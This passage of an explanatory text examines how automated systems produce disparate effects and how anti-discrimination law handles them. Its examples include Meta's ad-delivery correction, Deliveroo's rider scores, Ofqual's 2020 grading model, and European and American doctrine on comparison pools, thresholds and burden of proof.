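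The Défenseur recommended, rather than ordered, that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the delivery of job ads non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to report what they had done. According to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

### Meta's correction in the United States

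By then, Meta was already running the kind of correction the European bodies wanted, but in the United States. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. The settlement required Meta to build the Variance Reduction System, which it later voluntarily extended to American ads for jobs and credit.

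The system compares two groups of people for each ad. The first is everyone who fits the advertiser's chosen audience and has recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms, weighted by how many ads they saw. The second is the people who have seen this particular ad, weighted in the same way by views. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences between the groups' shares:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

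If men account for 50% of the eligible views but only 40% of the ad's actual views, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the views from women to men to remove the gap. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement required 91.7% to have a variance of 10% or less by sex, and 81% to have a variance of 10% or less by estimated race. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

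When the variance is too large, the software raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. In the invented example, doubling the garage's bid to $2 would make up for the woman's lower predicted chance of clicking, and the two ads would tie. The objective does not change, but the new bid offsets part of its effect. The software does not receive any individual's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that, if the system achieves its goal, the result is no different from using those characteristics directly.

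Imana, Shen and colleagues were the first to independently test the system on real ads. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads and declared one of each pair to be a housing ad, which switches the correction on. None of the ads was really for housing, because Meta can reject housing ads that advertisers fail to declare. In all 18 pairs that measured variance by race, it was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it was below 5% with the correction. Variance by sex was mostly small even without the correction.

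The race result is slightly weaker than it looks, because the researchers had no access to Meta's figures for eligible views and used the average audience of the corrected ads as their baseline. Corrected ads will be close to their own average, so the test shows convincingly that the system gives very different ads similar audiences, but not that those audiences match the eligible population.

The correction also reduced the number of people the ads reached by 9.82% on average and raised the price of reaching each person by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using an ad for a hair product, both groups saw the ad less. Lawyers and computer scientists call this levelling down, meaning that the gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains.

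The effect was much weaker for job and credit ads, where Meta had no legal targets to meet. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the uncorrected hair-product ad, 55–60% when the researchers declared it as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when they declared it as a housing ad. The comparison used a single ad, repeated on three audiences, so it is better read as a warning sign than as a measurement of the whole system.

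Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement's terms. The settlement measures balance by views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times would pass as perfectly balanced. It also gives every ad above a minimum size equal weight. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% had 78.9% of the views, so a company could meet the 81% target for race while leaving the largest ads, and therefore most views, uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this. An outside firm checks compliance, but Meta pays the firm and supplies the aggregated data it uses.

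The loss of reach was avoidable. The researchers divided a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of tests, this simple method reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. But it openly sorts people by race and sex, which Meta designed its system to avoid.

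## Why do some effects appear only after deployment?

The skew in Facebook's job ads was present from the start of each campaign, so Meta could have found it by testing before release. Other disparate effects arise only after deployment. A strike or a pandemic may create circumstances absent from the test data. The system may score different people from those in the test, or someone may use its scores for a purpose the designers did not intend. The system may also learn from its own outputs. In any of these ways, an objective that treated two groups alike in testing can later disadvantage one of them, even if the objective itself stays the same.

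### A circumstance missing from the test data

*Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) describes how the food delivery company Deliveroo let its self-employed couriers in Italy, known as riders, book shifts in an app. Each week the company estimated how many riders it needed and offered a matching number of slots. Riders with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and the rest from 5 p.m., when they could take only what was left.

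The score had two parts. "Participation" measured how often a rider was available at the busiest times, 8 to 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. "Reliability" measured how often a rider booked a shift and then failed to log in within its first 15 minutes. Riders could cancel without penalty at least 24 hours ahead, but a later cancellation or a missed shift lowered the score, whatever the reason.

If Deliveroo had checked this score for bias against union members using data from a month without a strike, it would have found nothing, because members and non-members would probably have missed shifts about equally often. The score covered the last 14 working days. A rider who normally missed one shift in that time, and then joined a two-day strike at short notice, would have had three absences on record instead of one.

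Three local unions sued in December 2019, arguing that the score penalised riders for striking, being ill or looking after a child. The Italian statute they relied on covers religion, belief, disability, age and sexual orientation but does not mention unions, so they first had to argue that "belief" includes union membership and activity. The Bologna labour court agreed, and on 31 December 2020 it held that the booking system was indirect discrimination. The rule on missed and late-cancelled shifts was neutral, but it put riders who went on strike at a particular disadvantage because the algorithm did not distinguish trivial reasons for absence from legally protected ones.

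Deliveroo argued that riders could cancel at any time before a shift without losing points, but its own contract and website contradicted this. It also suggested that strikers could log in and then make no deliveries. But riders had to travel to the delivery zone to log in, and the court considered turning up for work incompatible with striking. A witness testified that Deliveroo could already protect a rider's score after a system failure, or after an accident if the rider had consecutive shifts. The company could therefore take account of riders' reasons, at least those it had anticipated.

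Deliveroo had stopped using the system in November 2020, before the court ruled, but the court still ordered it to publish the decision. IOE's *Bologna Labour Court held a previously used algorithm of a platform company*, a note from an international employers' organisation, adds that Deliveroo had to modify its algorithm and pay €50,000 in damages.

### Different people from those in the data

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* explains that schools instead submitted the grades they believed their pupils would have achieved. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then standardised these grades. In each subject, its model gave a school roughly the same spread of grades as its earlier pupils had earned, adjusted for the 2020 pupils' previous exam results. The model assigned these grades to pupils in the order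 the school had ranked them.

A grading model like Ofqual's can predict a large school's overall results reasonably well and still be wrong about pupils who differ from their predecessors. If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in physics for three years, the model would award few or no top grades there, and a brilliant pupil ranked first could miss out. Last year's percentages are also a poor guide to this year's in small classes, because each pupil in a class of four makes up 25% of the results. Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' own grades where few pupils took a subject, and those grades tended to be more generous than the model's. Private schools have many small classes, so this probably helped them.

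Tes (2020) reported how the share of A and A* grades in A-levels, the exams taken at 18, changed from 2019 to 2020 for each type of school.

| Type of school | Rise in the share of A and A* grades |
|---|---|
| Private | 4.7 percentage points (43.9% to 48.6%) |
| Comprehensive | 2.0 points |
| Academy | 1.7 points |
| Grammar (selective state school) | 1.2 points |

At grade C and above, however, comprehensives gained slightly more than private schools, 2.5 points against 2.3, according to Schools Week (2020). Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) compared the teachers' grades that schools had submitted with the grades the model produced. Overall, the adjustments were similar for richer and poorer pupils, but they were larger for richer pupils at A and A* and larger for poorer pupils at lower grades. Because this comparison starts from the teachers'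 grades, it would miss any bias the teachers had.

Neither social class nor type of school is a protected characteristic in British law, so these gaps alone would not support a claim of indirect discrimination. They are still a good example of how a model can look acceptable on average but fail particular people. Ofqual knew of the risk to exceptional pupils and later published a report on how it had tried to identify those for whom the model might be unreliable (Ofqual, 2020). By then, after a public outcry in August 2020, pupils had received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one.

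### Which fairness measurements carry over

A system that was fair in one population may not stay fair in another, depending partly on what the developer measured. In an invented example, a hiring model selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups. During testing, half of the applicants in each group are qualified. After release, the employer advertises more widely among group B, and the qualified share of that group's applicants falls to a quarter.

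| | Group A | Group B in testing | Group B after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are qualified | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 80% | 57% |

The model makes errors at the same rates as before, but the selection-rate ratio, group B's selection rate divided by group A's, has dropped from 1 to 0.7. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that if only the share of qualified people in each group changes, equal error rates stay equal, but selection rates and the chances that a selected person is qualified may become unequal. A developer who tested only error rates may therefore be surprised by a gap in hiring rates.

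The proof assumes that the model's data on qualified people still looks the same in each group. This assumption fails during a strike, because a dependable rider who takes part has the record of an undependable one. Deliveroo could then infer little about what happens next, even from equal error rates.

A group's average accuracy can also change after deployment because its mix of easy and hard cases changes. Suppose a model is right about 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, and 80% of the cases in each group are easy. The model is then right 90% of the time for both groups. If group B's share of easy cases falls to 40% after release, the model will be right about that group only 80% of the time, even though its accuracy on each kind of case has not changed. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) analyses this problem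 for test data that cover only a selected part of the population. Under certain assumptions, the best possible model for the selected people also makes the best predictions for everyone else, but its average performance, overall and within each group, will generally still change. A new gap in accuracy therefore does not prove that the model has started treating a group differently, though people in that group do receive more wrong decisions.

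A developer who knows how the population will change can partly allow for it by reweighting the test results. If people over 50 make up 10% of the test data but will make up 30% of users, each of their results should count three times as much. But if the test includes few people over 50, a handful of odd cases could dominate the estimate. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) proposes keeping the weights closer to the original mix in fairness evaluations, which accepts a little bias in return for less noise. Reweighting cannot help with a circumstance that is missing from the data, such as when the test includes no strikers.

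### A score used for another purpose

In the formula *M* = *T* + *e*, *T* is what the score's users care about. If they use the score for a new purpose, *T* changes and so does the error, even though the software calculates *M* the same way. Duke Power's aptitude tests are an early example. The Supreme Court noted in *Griggs* that neither test was intended to measure the ability to learn a particular job, which is what the company needed to know.

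A current lawsuit alleges that Meta did something similar with its own staff. In April 2026 the company announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of the employees it had selected sued in a federal court in California. According to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026), they allege that Meta chose whom to lay off with the help of several AI tools, including productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity and messages, software that assisted with performance reviews, and dashboards showing how much each employee used AI.

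A company might reasonably use such a dashboard to find out which teams have adopted its new tools, and a low figure for someone on maternity leave would then do no harm. If managers used the same figure to decide whom to dismiss, as the plaintiffs allege, they would be treating months of lawful absence as poor performance. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, quote the complaint's argument that many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by people on protected leave or people whose disability reduces their output.

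All 26 plaintiffs had taken protected leave. They sued under leave, disability and pregnancy laws, and they also claim disparate impact on women, who take more leave for pregnancy and caregiving. Eight plaintiffs are women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four are men who took parental leave. Because the plaintiffs chose to sue, these counts are not evidence of the pattern among all 8,000.

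Meta denies the claims. One of its human resources directors declared to the court that business leaders, not AI, made the selections. She said they used criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and skills, and did not select any plaintiff because of leave or disability. No court has decided which account is true. Even if Meta's is, the selections could still have disadvantaged employees who took leave, depending on how the performance ratings treated those months, because managers can rely on skewed scores just as software can.

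On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found "serious questions going to the merits" but not that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He also held that private arbitrators could later remedy most of the harm, except perhaps for four plaintiffs whose visas depended on their jobs. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) quotes his description of the plaintiffs' basic difficulty, that "they were not in the rooms where it happened". *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 24 August he said they were unlikely to win a preliminary injunction either. He thought the claims probably belong in arbitration, where the plaintiffs can ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. Arbitration is confidential, so other workers might never hear of a disparate effect even if such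 an audit found one.

### Outputs that become the next training data

When developers retrain a model on the results of its own decisions, a trivial difference at launch can become a large one. For example, an app might show profiles from two groups, A and B, which users like equally often when they see them. By chance, group A gets 55% of the likes in the first week. If the app then divides views in proportion to likes, group A will keep getting about 55% of both. More data will not correct this, because the number of likes depends on the number of views. If the app instead favours popular profiles more strongly by dividing views in proportion to the square of each group's likes, group A's share grows to 60% in the second week, 69% in the third and 83% in the fourth. A test in the first week would have found only a small gap. The Dutch dating app Breeze suspected a loop of this kind, although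 its initial difference probably came from users' real preferences rather than chance.

A system's outputs can affect its later inputs even if it is never retrained. Deliveroo's formula was fixed, but riders with low scores booked their slots last. If other riders had already taken the weekend evening slots, late bookers could not work the hours that counted towards participation, so a low score one week would have made a low score the next week more likely. The unions' case did not depend on this effect, which would have been common only if those slots filled quickly.

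The best protection against feedback loops is some data that the system's own choices have not shaped. The US tax authority gets such data from random audits. A bank that lends only to applicants its model approves lacks this data, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

### What a developer can foresee

Some effects that appear only after deployment can be predicted from the rule alone. A rule that rewards presence or unbroken activity will penalise people who are absent for a reason the law protects, such as illness, pregnancy or, under the Bologna court's reading of "belief", a strike. This was foreseeable without data in Deliveroo's case, because its rule lowered a rider's score for a missed shift whatever the reason. In Purificato's account, the court also relied on how the rule worked, not on a statistical comparison of strikers with other riders.

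A developer can apply the same check to many objectives by going through everything that lowers a score and asking who might do it for a protected reason. For a trained model, the check applies to the definition of the target variable. A model that predicts how many shifts someone will complete next year will give lower scores to people whose data suggest they will take parental leave, even if its designers never considered leave. An auditor can also test for the effect by creating two identical work records, adding a month of sick leave to one and comparing the scores.

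Reading the rule may also suggest a fix. If one employee completes 120 tasks in a year and another completes 60 in six months before going on leave, the second employee's annual total is half the first's, but both average ten tasks per month worked. Dividing by time worked would remove that penalty for leave, but it would not help someone whose disability makes each task take longer.

Other late effects are harder to predict from a rule's wording because they depend on next year's applicants or on how managers later use the scores, so the developer or deployer has to keep checking after release. Even when the direction of an effect is obvious, measuring its size requires data.

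## What must be shown before a rule has to be justified?

A disparate effect can oblige whoever applies a rule to justify it, but does not by itself make the rule unlawful. The claimant must first make a prima facie case. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) divide the European version into three parts: a harm has happened or is likely, it significantly affects a protected group, and it affects that group disproportionately compared with others in a similar situation. To prove this, the claimant has to specify which rule is at fault, which groups to compare and how large the difference is. A developer testing an objective before release has to make the same choices, but without an opponent to dispute them.

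### Which part of the system is the rule?

European courts read the phrase "provision, criterion or practice" broadly. According to Howard, a claimant need not say which of the three words applies. She favours the broad reading because it moves the argument on to whether the rule is justified, where a court can weigh more considerations.

American law is stricter because a claimant normally has to isolate one practice, which a rejected applicant would struggle to do among a model's hundreds of inputs. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a court treat the whole decision-making process as one practice if the claimant can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A neural network would probably qualify, but a formula with known weights would not.

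An objective offers several candidates for the rule, and a developer can test each by changing it and leaving everything else alone.

| Possible rule | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model with its pass mark | "Applicants must score at least 70" | Compare those who pass with those who applied |
| Target variable | Predict cost | Retrain on another target with the same inputs |
| One weight | Income counts for 40% of a tenant's score | Change the weight and recalculate |
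| Cut-off | 70 instead of 60 | Move it and recount |

A claimant will usually find the first rule easiest to name. In *Essop*, the claim about the Home Office's skills test, the rule was simply the requirement to pass, and nobody had to identify which questions caused the disadvantage. A developer needs a more precise answer to know what to change. The judgment offers a useful criterion by describing the rule as a "but for" cause, meaning that the disadvantage would disappear without it. The health-cost researchers applied much the same test when they changed only the target.

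Wachter and colleagues point out that courts have judged complicated systems, such as public housing in Hungary, by splitting them into separate policies and assessing each one. They doubt that a complex model can be split this way. The tests in the table partly address this problem, since a developer can replace a target or move a cut-off even if they cannot interpret the model's internal workings.

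A cut-off can cause a disadvantage even when it does not decide who gets the benefit. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) consider a hypothetical lender whose software withholds any prediction that is too uncertain and leaves the decision to a loan officer. They measure uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain prediction to 1 for a 50% chance. With a threshold of 0.8 bits, the officer would decide alone whenever the predicted chance of default was between about 24% and 76%. Lenders often have less data on groups they used to reject, so more applicants from those groups would wait longer and have their outcome depend on which officer they got. The researchers argue that this difference in procedure is itself a disadvantage under Britain's Equality Act.

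### Compared with whom?

The choice of comparison pool can reverse a finding. The UK Supreme Court decided *Essop* together with the case of Mr Naeem, an imam employed as a prison chaplain. Chaplains' pay rose with length of service, and when Mr Naeem became a salaried employee in 2004, it took 17 years to reach the top of the scale. The Prison Service had employed no salaried Muslim chaplains before 2002 because it thought there were too few Muslim prisoners. In April 2011, Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811.

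The Employment Tribunal compared all chaplains and found that the pay scale put Muslims at a disadvantage. The Employment Appeal Tribunal left out everyone hired before 2002 and found no indirect discrimination. The UK Supreme Court restored the full comparison pool, because the pay scale affected every chaplain and the law gave no reason to leave some of them out. *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017), the full judgment published by Employment Cases Update, cites an earlier judge's warning that a pool must not incorporate the disputed condition. Leaving out the longest-serving chaplains would have done this, since length of service was what the claimant, Mr Naeem, was complaining about. He still lost, because the Employment Tribunal had found the pay scale justified.

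The same mistake is easy to make with software. Suppose a job ad could reach 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the platform shows it to 800 of the men and 200 of the women. One in ten of those who see it applies, and the employer hires a quarter of the applicants of each sex. The hiring rates are equal among the 80 men and 20 women who apply. But of the 2,000 people the ad could have reached, the employer hires 20 men and 5 women, so men are four times as likely to get a job. Comparing applicants tests only the employer's selection, so an audit of the platform's delivery should use the full audience.

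The pool also has to match the rule's geographical reach. Wachter and colleagues report that the EU's court rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany. They ask how far the reach of a job advertised by Amazon would extend. The pool could arguably be the whole world, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants. The last choice is risky if the model under test also decides who counts as qualified.

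The claimant must also name the disadvantaged group. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a car-loan lender asked for extra identification because of the borrower's country of birth. The EU's court refused to treat country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin and asked for a specific comparison. Tobler (2022), in *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78*, finds that the Court has so far required a particular sub-group for ethnic origin and religion but not for every other ground. A rule that burdens all foreigners about equally may therefore not have to be justified. An auditor with only nationality data could find a large gap and still not have shown what EU law requires.

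### How large a difference?

Suppose a firm scores 600 men and 400 women, and 480 men and 240 women pass. The pass rates are 80% for men and 60% for women, so the gap is 20 percentage points and the selection-rate ratio is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75.

The American four-fifths guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a disparate effect. If 16 more women had passed, their rate would have been 64% and the ratio exactly 0.8. The 0.8 threshold comes from guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and the change would not affect how other agencies use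 the guidelines. Title VII would stay the same. According to an EEOC statement, the agency can make binding rules under that law only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

A ratio does not show whether the gap could be a coincidence. The usual check is a two-proportion *z* test, which divides the gap by the typical size of a gap that chance would produce if both groups really had the same pass rate:

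*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

In the example, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of men and women, and *p* is the overall pass rate, 72%. The denominator is about 0.029, so *z* is 0.20 ÷ 0.029, or about 6.9. Statisticians commonly call a result significant when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance about one time in 20 if men and women were equally likely to pass. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a *z* of 6.9.

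The ratio and the test can disagree, because *z* depends heavily on the number of people.

| People scored | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 men, 5 women | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 600 men, 400 women | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| 600,000 men, 400,000 women | 80% | 79.5% | 0.99 | 6.1 |

The small firm breaches the guideline, but its result could easily be due to chance. The gap in the last row is almost certainly real, but it affects only one woman in 200. Wachter and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a drug can have a statistically significant effect that is too small to help anyone. They would rather give courts figures on a gap's size than significance tests.

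The ratio also depends on the pass mark. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages of 60 and 55 and a standard deviation of 10. A pass mark of 50 admits 84% of the first group and 69% of the second, a ratio of 0.82. A pass mark of 70 admits 16% and 7%, a ratio of 0.42, although the gap between these rates has narrowed from 15 percentage points to 9. A developer who does not know where customers will set the pass mark should therefore calculate the ratio across the whole likely range.

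European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths figure. The claimant must show a "particular disadvantage", and the courts use phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more". In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's court considered a British rule that allowed only employees with two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. It said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women who could meet the requirement, which were 77.4% and 68.9%. The ratio was 0.89, and the Court thought the difference too small. It added that a smaller gap could be enough if it was persistent and fairly constant over a long period. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) says that Britain has deliberately avoided fixed thresholds.

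The EU's court has often ignored its own advice and looked only at who made up the disadvantaged group. It found a prima facie case where women were 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the people affected, and one of its advisers thought 60% would probably be too low. In the scoring example, women are 160 of the 280 people who failed, or 57%. A result that breaches the American guideline might therefore not establish a prima facie case in a European court that used this method.

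Wachter and colleagues put the two methods into formulas. Let *D* be the protected group's share of the people who lose out and *A* its share of those who do well:

demographic disparity: *D* > *A*

negative dominance: *D* > 50% > *A*

The second formula works badly for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a decision harms 10 of each. Black employees are only half of those harmed, so there is no negative dominance, even though the decision harmed every Black employee and only a tenth of the white ones. The researchers think this formula survived because the early European cases were about sex, and both formulas give the same answer when the two groups are the same size. They want courts to use the first formula.

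A developer may have no outcome data to put in either formula. Howard explains that the EU changed its definition in 2000 partly because many countries lacked statistics on ethnicity and sexual orientation. The new wording followed *O'Flynn*, a 1996 case in which it was enough to show that a rule was liable to affect migrant workers more. In another case, a German state gave priority to job applicants who had done military service. Since only men had to serve, the EU's court did not need figures to see that women were at a disadvantage.

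### Statistics and the burden of proof

When statistics exist, they can be enough to make the other side explain the difference they show. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), Roma families challenged the use of standardised tests to place children in special schools, which taught a reduced curriculum. Roma were about 2% of the country's population, but estimates of their share of the pupils in special classes ranged from 50% to 90%. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the figures were not entirely reliable but thought they showed a dominant trend. The government then had to show that the difference was not discriminatory, and it failed. The families did not need exact figures, which is encouraging for auditors who have to estimate race from names and addresses.

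In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company put its meters six or seven metres up, out of customers' reach, in a mostly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she could not read her meter. The company blamed widespread tampering, which it treated as common knowledge without producing evidence. The EU's court held that a neutral measure causes a "particular disadvantage" if it disadvantages far more people of one ethnic origin than others, even if the disadvantage is not serious or obvious. Once the facts suggested discrimination, the company had to prove that there was none.

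Britain's Equality Act has a similar rule. If the facts, without another explanation, would allow a court to conclude that discrimination occurred, the court must reach that conclusion unless the defendant shows otherwise. The Dutch equality body applied the same principle when it accepted Global Witness's advertising tests and found that Meta had not rebutted them.

### Must anyone know the reason?

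In *Essop*, the UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain why a rule puts their group at a disadvantage, because no version of the definition of indirect discrimination since 1975 had required it. Ethnic minority and older candidates passed a Home Office test less often than others, and the likelihood of either gap arising by chance was 0.1%. The Home Office's defence was that the claimants could not explain the gaps, and an employment judge and the Court of Appeal had both sided with it. Lady Hale, who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment, gave the example of chess. There is no generally accepted explanation for women's lower average grades, but an employer who demanded a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage.

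When the reason for the disadvantage is known, it does not have to be the employer's fault or have anything to do with the protected characteristic. It may be biological, such as height, social, such as who looks after children, or another of the employer's rules. The Court of Appeal had ruled against Mr Naeem because recent start dates were not "peculiar" to Muslims. Lady Hale replied that the same was true of almost any disadvantage, since doing most of the childcare is not peculiar to women either.

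The Home Office also worried that undeserving candidates would benefit from other people's claims. The Court answered that an employer may show a particular candidate failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing or not turning up.

The claimant still has to prove that the rule caused the disadvantage, and a correlation is not always enough. This should be fairly easy with an automated decision, because the software rejects everyone below the cut-off, so the claimant needs the model's results but not its code. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns that AI can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. She argues that the Civil Rights Act still applies to such tools. Under *Essop*, not knowing the reasons does not help the employer and may make the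 rule harder to justify.

Getting the results is harder. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a bank that automatically refuses a customer's loan application on its website. The customer cannot see why, or whether the bank refuses women more often. In two cases about access to employment and training, the EU's court held that claimants had no right to other candidates' data.

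The US government now favours a stricter test of causation. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), a Courthouse News report, describes the Office of Legal Counsel's demand for "robust causality", under which the claimant would have to show that the disputed practice itself caused the gap, not external factors or other practices. A strict version of this requirement would be hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the gap in diplomas came from segregated schools that Duke Power did not run. It would also help the developer of any model that reproduces an existing inequality.

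### When should a comparison allow for other differences?

A raw gap can mislead when the groups differ in some other way. For example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study. The gap was far too large to be due to chance, but no department showed a significant bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In published data for six departments, half of the men but 7% of the women had applied to the two with the highest admission rates.

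Wachter and colleagues propose that European courts use a measure called conditional demographic disparity for such cases. It repeats the comparison among people who share some attribute *R*, such as the department they applied to:

*D*ᵣ > *A*ᵣ

In the six departments together, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted, so *D* was greater than *A*. When the researchers compared applicants within each department and averaged the results by department size, women made up 40% of those rejected and 42% of those admitted, so the disparity slightly reversed. The measure gives the size of a disparity, but the court must decide whether that disparity is unlawful. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) used the measure in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* to check a bias-reduction method on three standard datasets, and the method's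 performance differed in each.

The choice of *R* can hide a disadvantage, because *R* may itself reflect it. If the health-cost researchers had compared patients with the same expected spending rather than equally ill patients, they would have found almost no disparity. A Muslim and a Christian chaplain who started on the same day and had the same appraisals would have earned the same, so allowing for length of service would have hidden Mr Naeem's disadvantage. Even at Berkeley, allowing for department would hide any unfairness in how the university divided places among departments.

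Conditioning can also shift the burden of proof unfairly. If an employer defends a disparity by saying that women score lower because they have less experience, it should have to show that experience matters for the job. An auditor who includes experience in *R* has accepted that defence without testing it. The safest course is to report the raw disparity first and then each conditional one, with the reason for choosing each attribute. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of attributes to the courts, because developers have no democratic authority to make it.

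### Small groups and combined characteristics

Every added attribute makes the groups smaller. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that one can compare people of different ethnicities with the same income or the same height, but it is harder to find enough people who match on both. If an auditor divided the 400 women in the scoring example by five income bands, four levels of education and three regions, the 60 groups would average fewer than seven women each.

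Searching many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual threshold for significance, an auditor who tests 60 groups in a fair system should expect about three apparent disparities by chance. Wachter and colleagues recommend testing a group on its own only if there was a reason to suspect bias before anyone looked at the figures, and combining the results otherwise. The Home Office's consultants dealt with small numbers by merging all non-white candidates into one category. This made the analysis more reliable, but it could have hidden differences between ethnic groups. The courts in *Essop* did not decide whether it was appropriate.

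Some disadvantages appear only when an auditor combines characteristics. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups take a test, and 80% of white women and Black men pass, but only 60% of Black women and white men do. Men and women both pass at 70%, as do Black and white candidates, so an auditor who checks sex and race separately finds no difference. But Black women pass at only three quarters of the rate of white women.

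EU law has offered little help in such cases. In *Parris* (2016), a lecturer's pension scheme would provide for his civil partner only if they had entered the partnership before he turned 60. They had been together for 30 years, but the law did not allow civil partnerships until after that birthday. The EU's court considered age and sexual orientation separately, found no discrimination on either ground, and held that combining the two could not create any. An auditor should check combinations anyway, because some national laws recognise them and because the gap in the law does not reduce the harm to the people affected.

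### What about groups the law does not protect?

Critics often object that these tests cover too few people. A model sorts people by whatever predicts its target, and the resulting groups may have no name. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a lender that rejects applicants for using an Android phone, which may indicate a low income. British law does not forbid this in itself, because poverty is not a protected characteristic. Some protected groups are also covered only in certain settings. EU directives forbid discrimination based on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation at work but not in the sale of goods and services, although many national laws go further.

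One reply is that the law on indirect discrimination already covers some of these cases. If Android users in a country are disproportionately from one ethnic minority, the rule about phones may put that minority at a particular disadvantage, and the lender would have to justify it. The law would not help a poor applicant from the majority on this ground.

Another option is to extend the list of protected grounds. Tobler notes that EU countries may add grounds and that the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is open. But the Charter applies only together with other EU law, so it does not create a general right to challenge any algorithm. Wachter has proposed a theory of "artificial immutability", which would protect groups created by algorithms as if their members shared a characteristic they could not change. The theory fits people who do not know which group a model has put them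 in, since they can hardly leave it. But almost every model creates such groups, so courts would need a way to tell a harmful grouping from an ordinary one.

Zuiderveen Borgesius prefers separate rules for each sector, because the risks of differential treatment differ between sectors such as insurance and policing. Until such rules exist, discrimination law will seldom require anyone to justify a disparity affecting Android users, even though a developer can calculate a selection-rate ratio for them as easily as for women.

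## When does a neutral-looking objective count as direct discrimination?

A European company accused of indirect discrimination can win by justifying its rule, but that defence almost disappears if a court classes the same conduct as direct discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition software makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The company could answer a claim of indirect discrimination by arguing that no other measure would keep passengers safe, but that argument would generally be irrelevant to a claim of direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's court stopped insurers from using sex to set premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims. Age is the main exception, because EU and British law let employers justify treating people differently by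 age.

If a model relies on something too closely tied to a protected characteristic, a court may find direct discrimination even though the model's rule looks neutral. This risk arises mostly in Europe, because disparate treatment in American law is narrower than direct discrimination in European law. American developers have more reason to worry about being accused of discriminating against one group by adjusting an objective to help another.

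### Free swimming for pensioners

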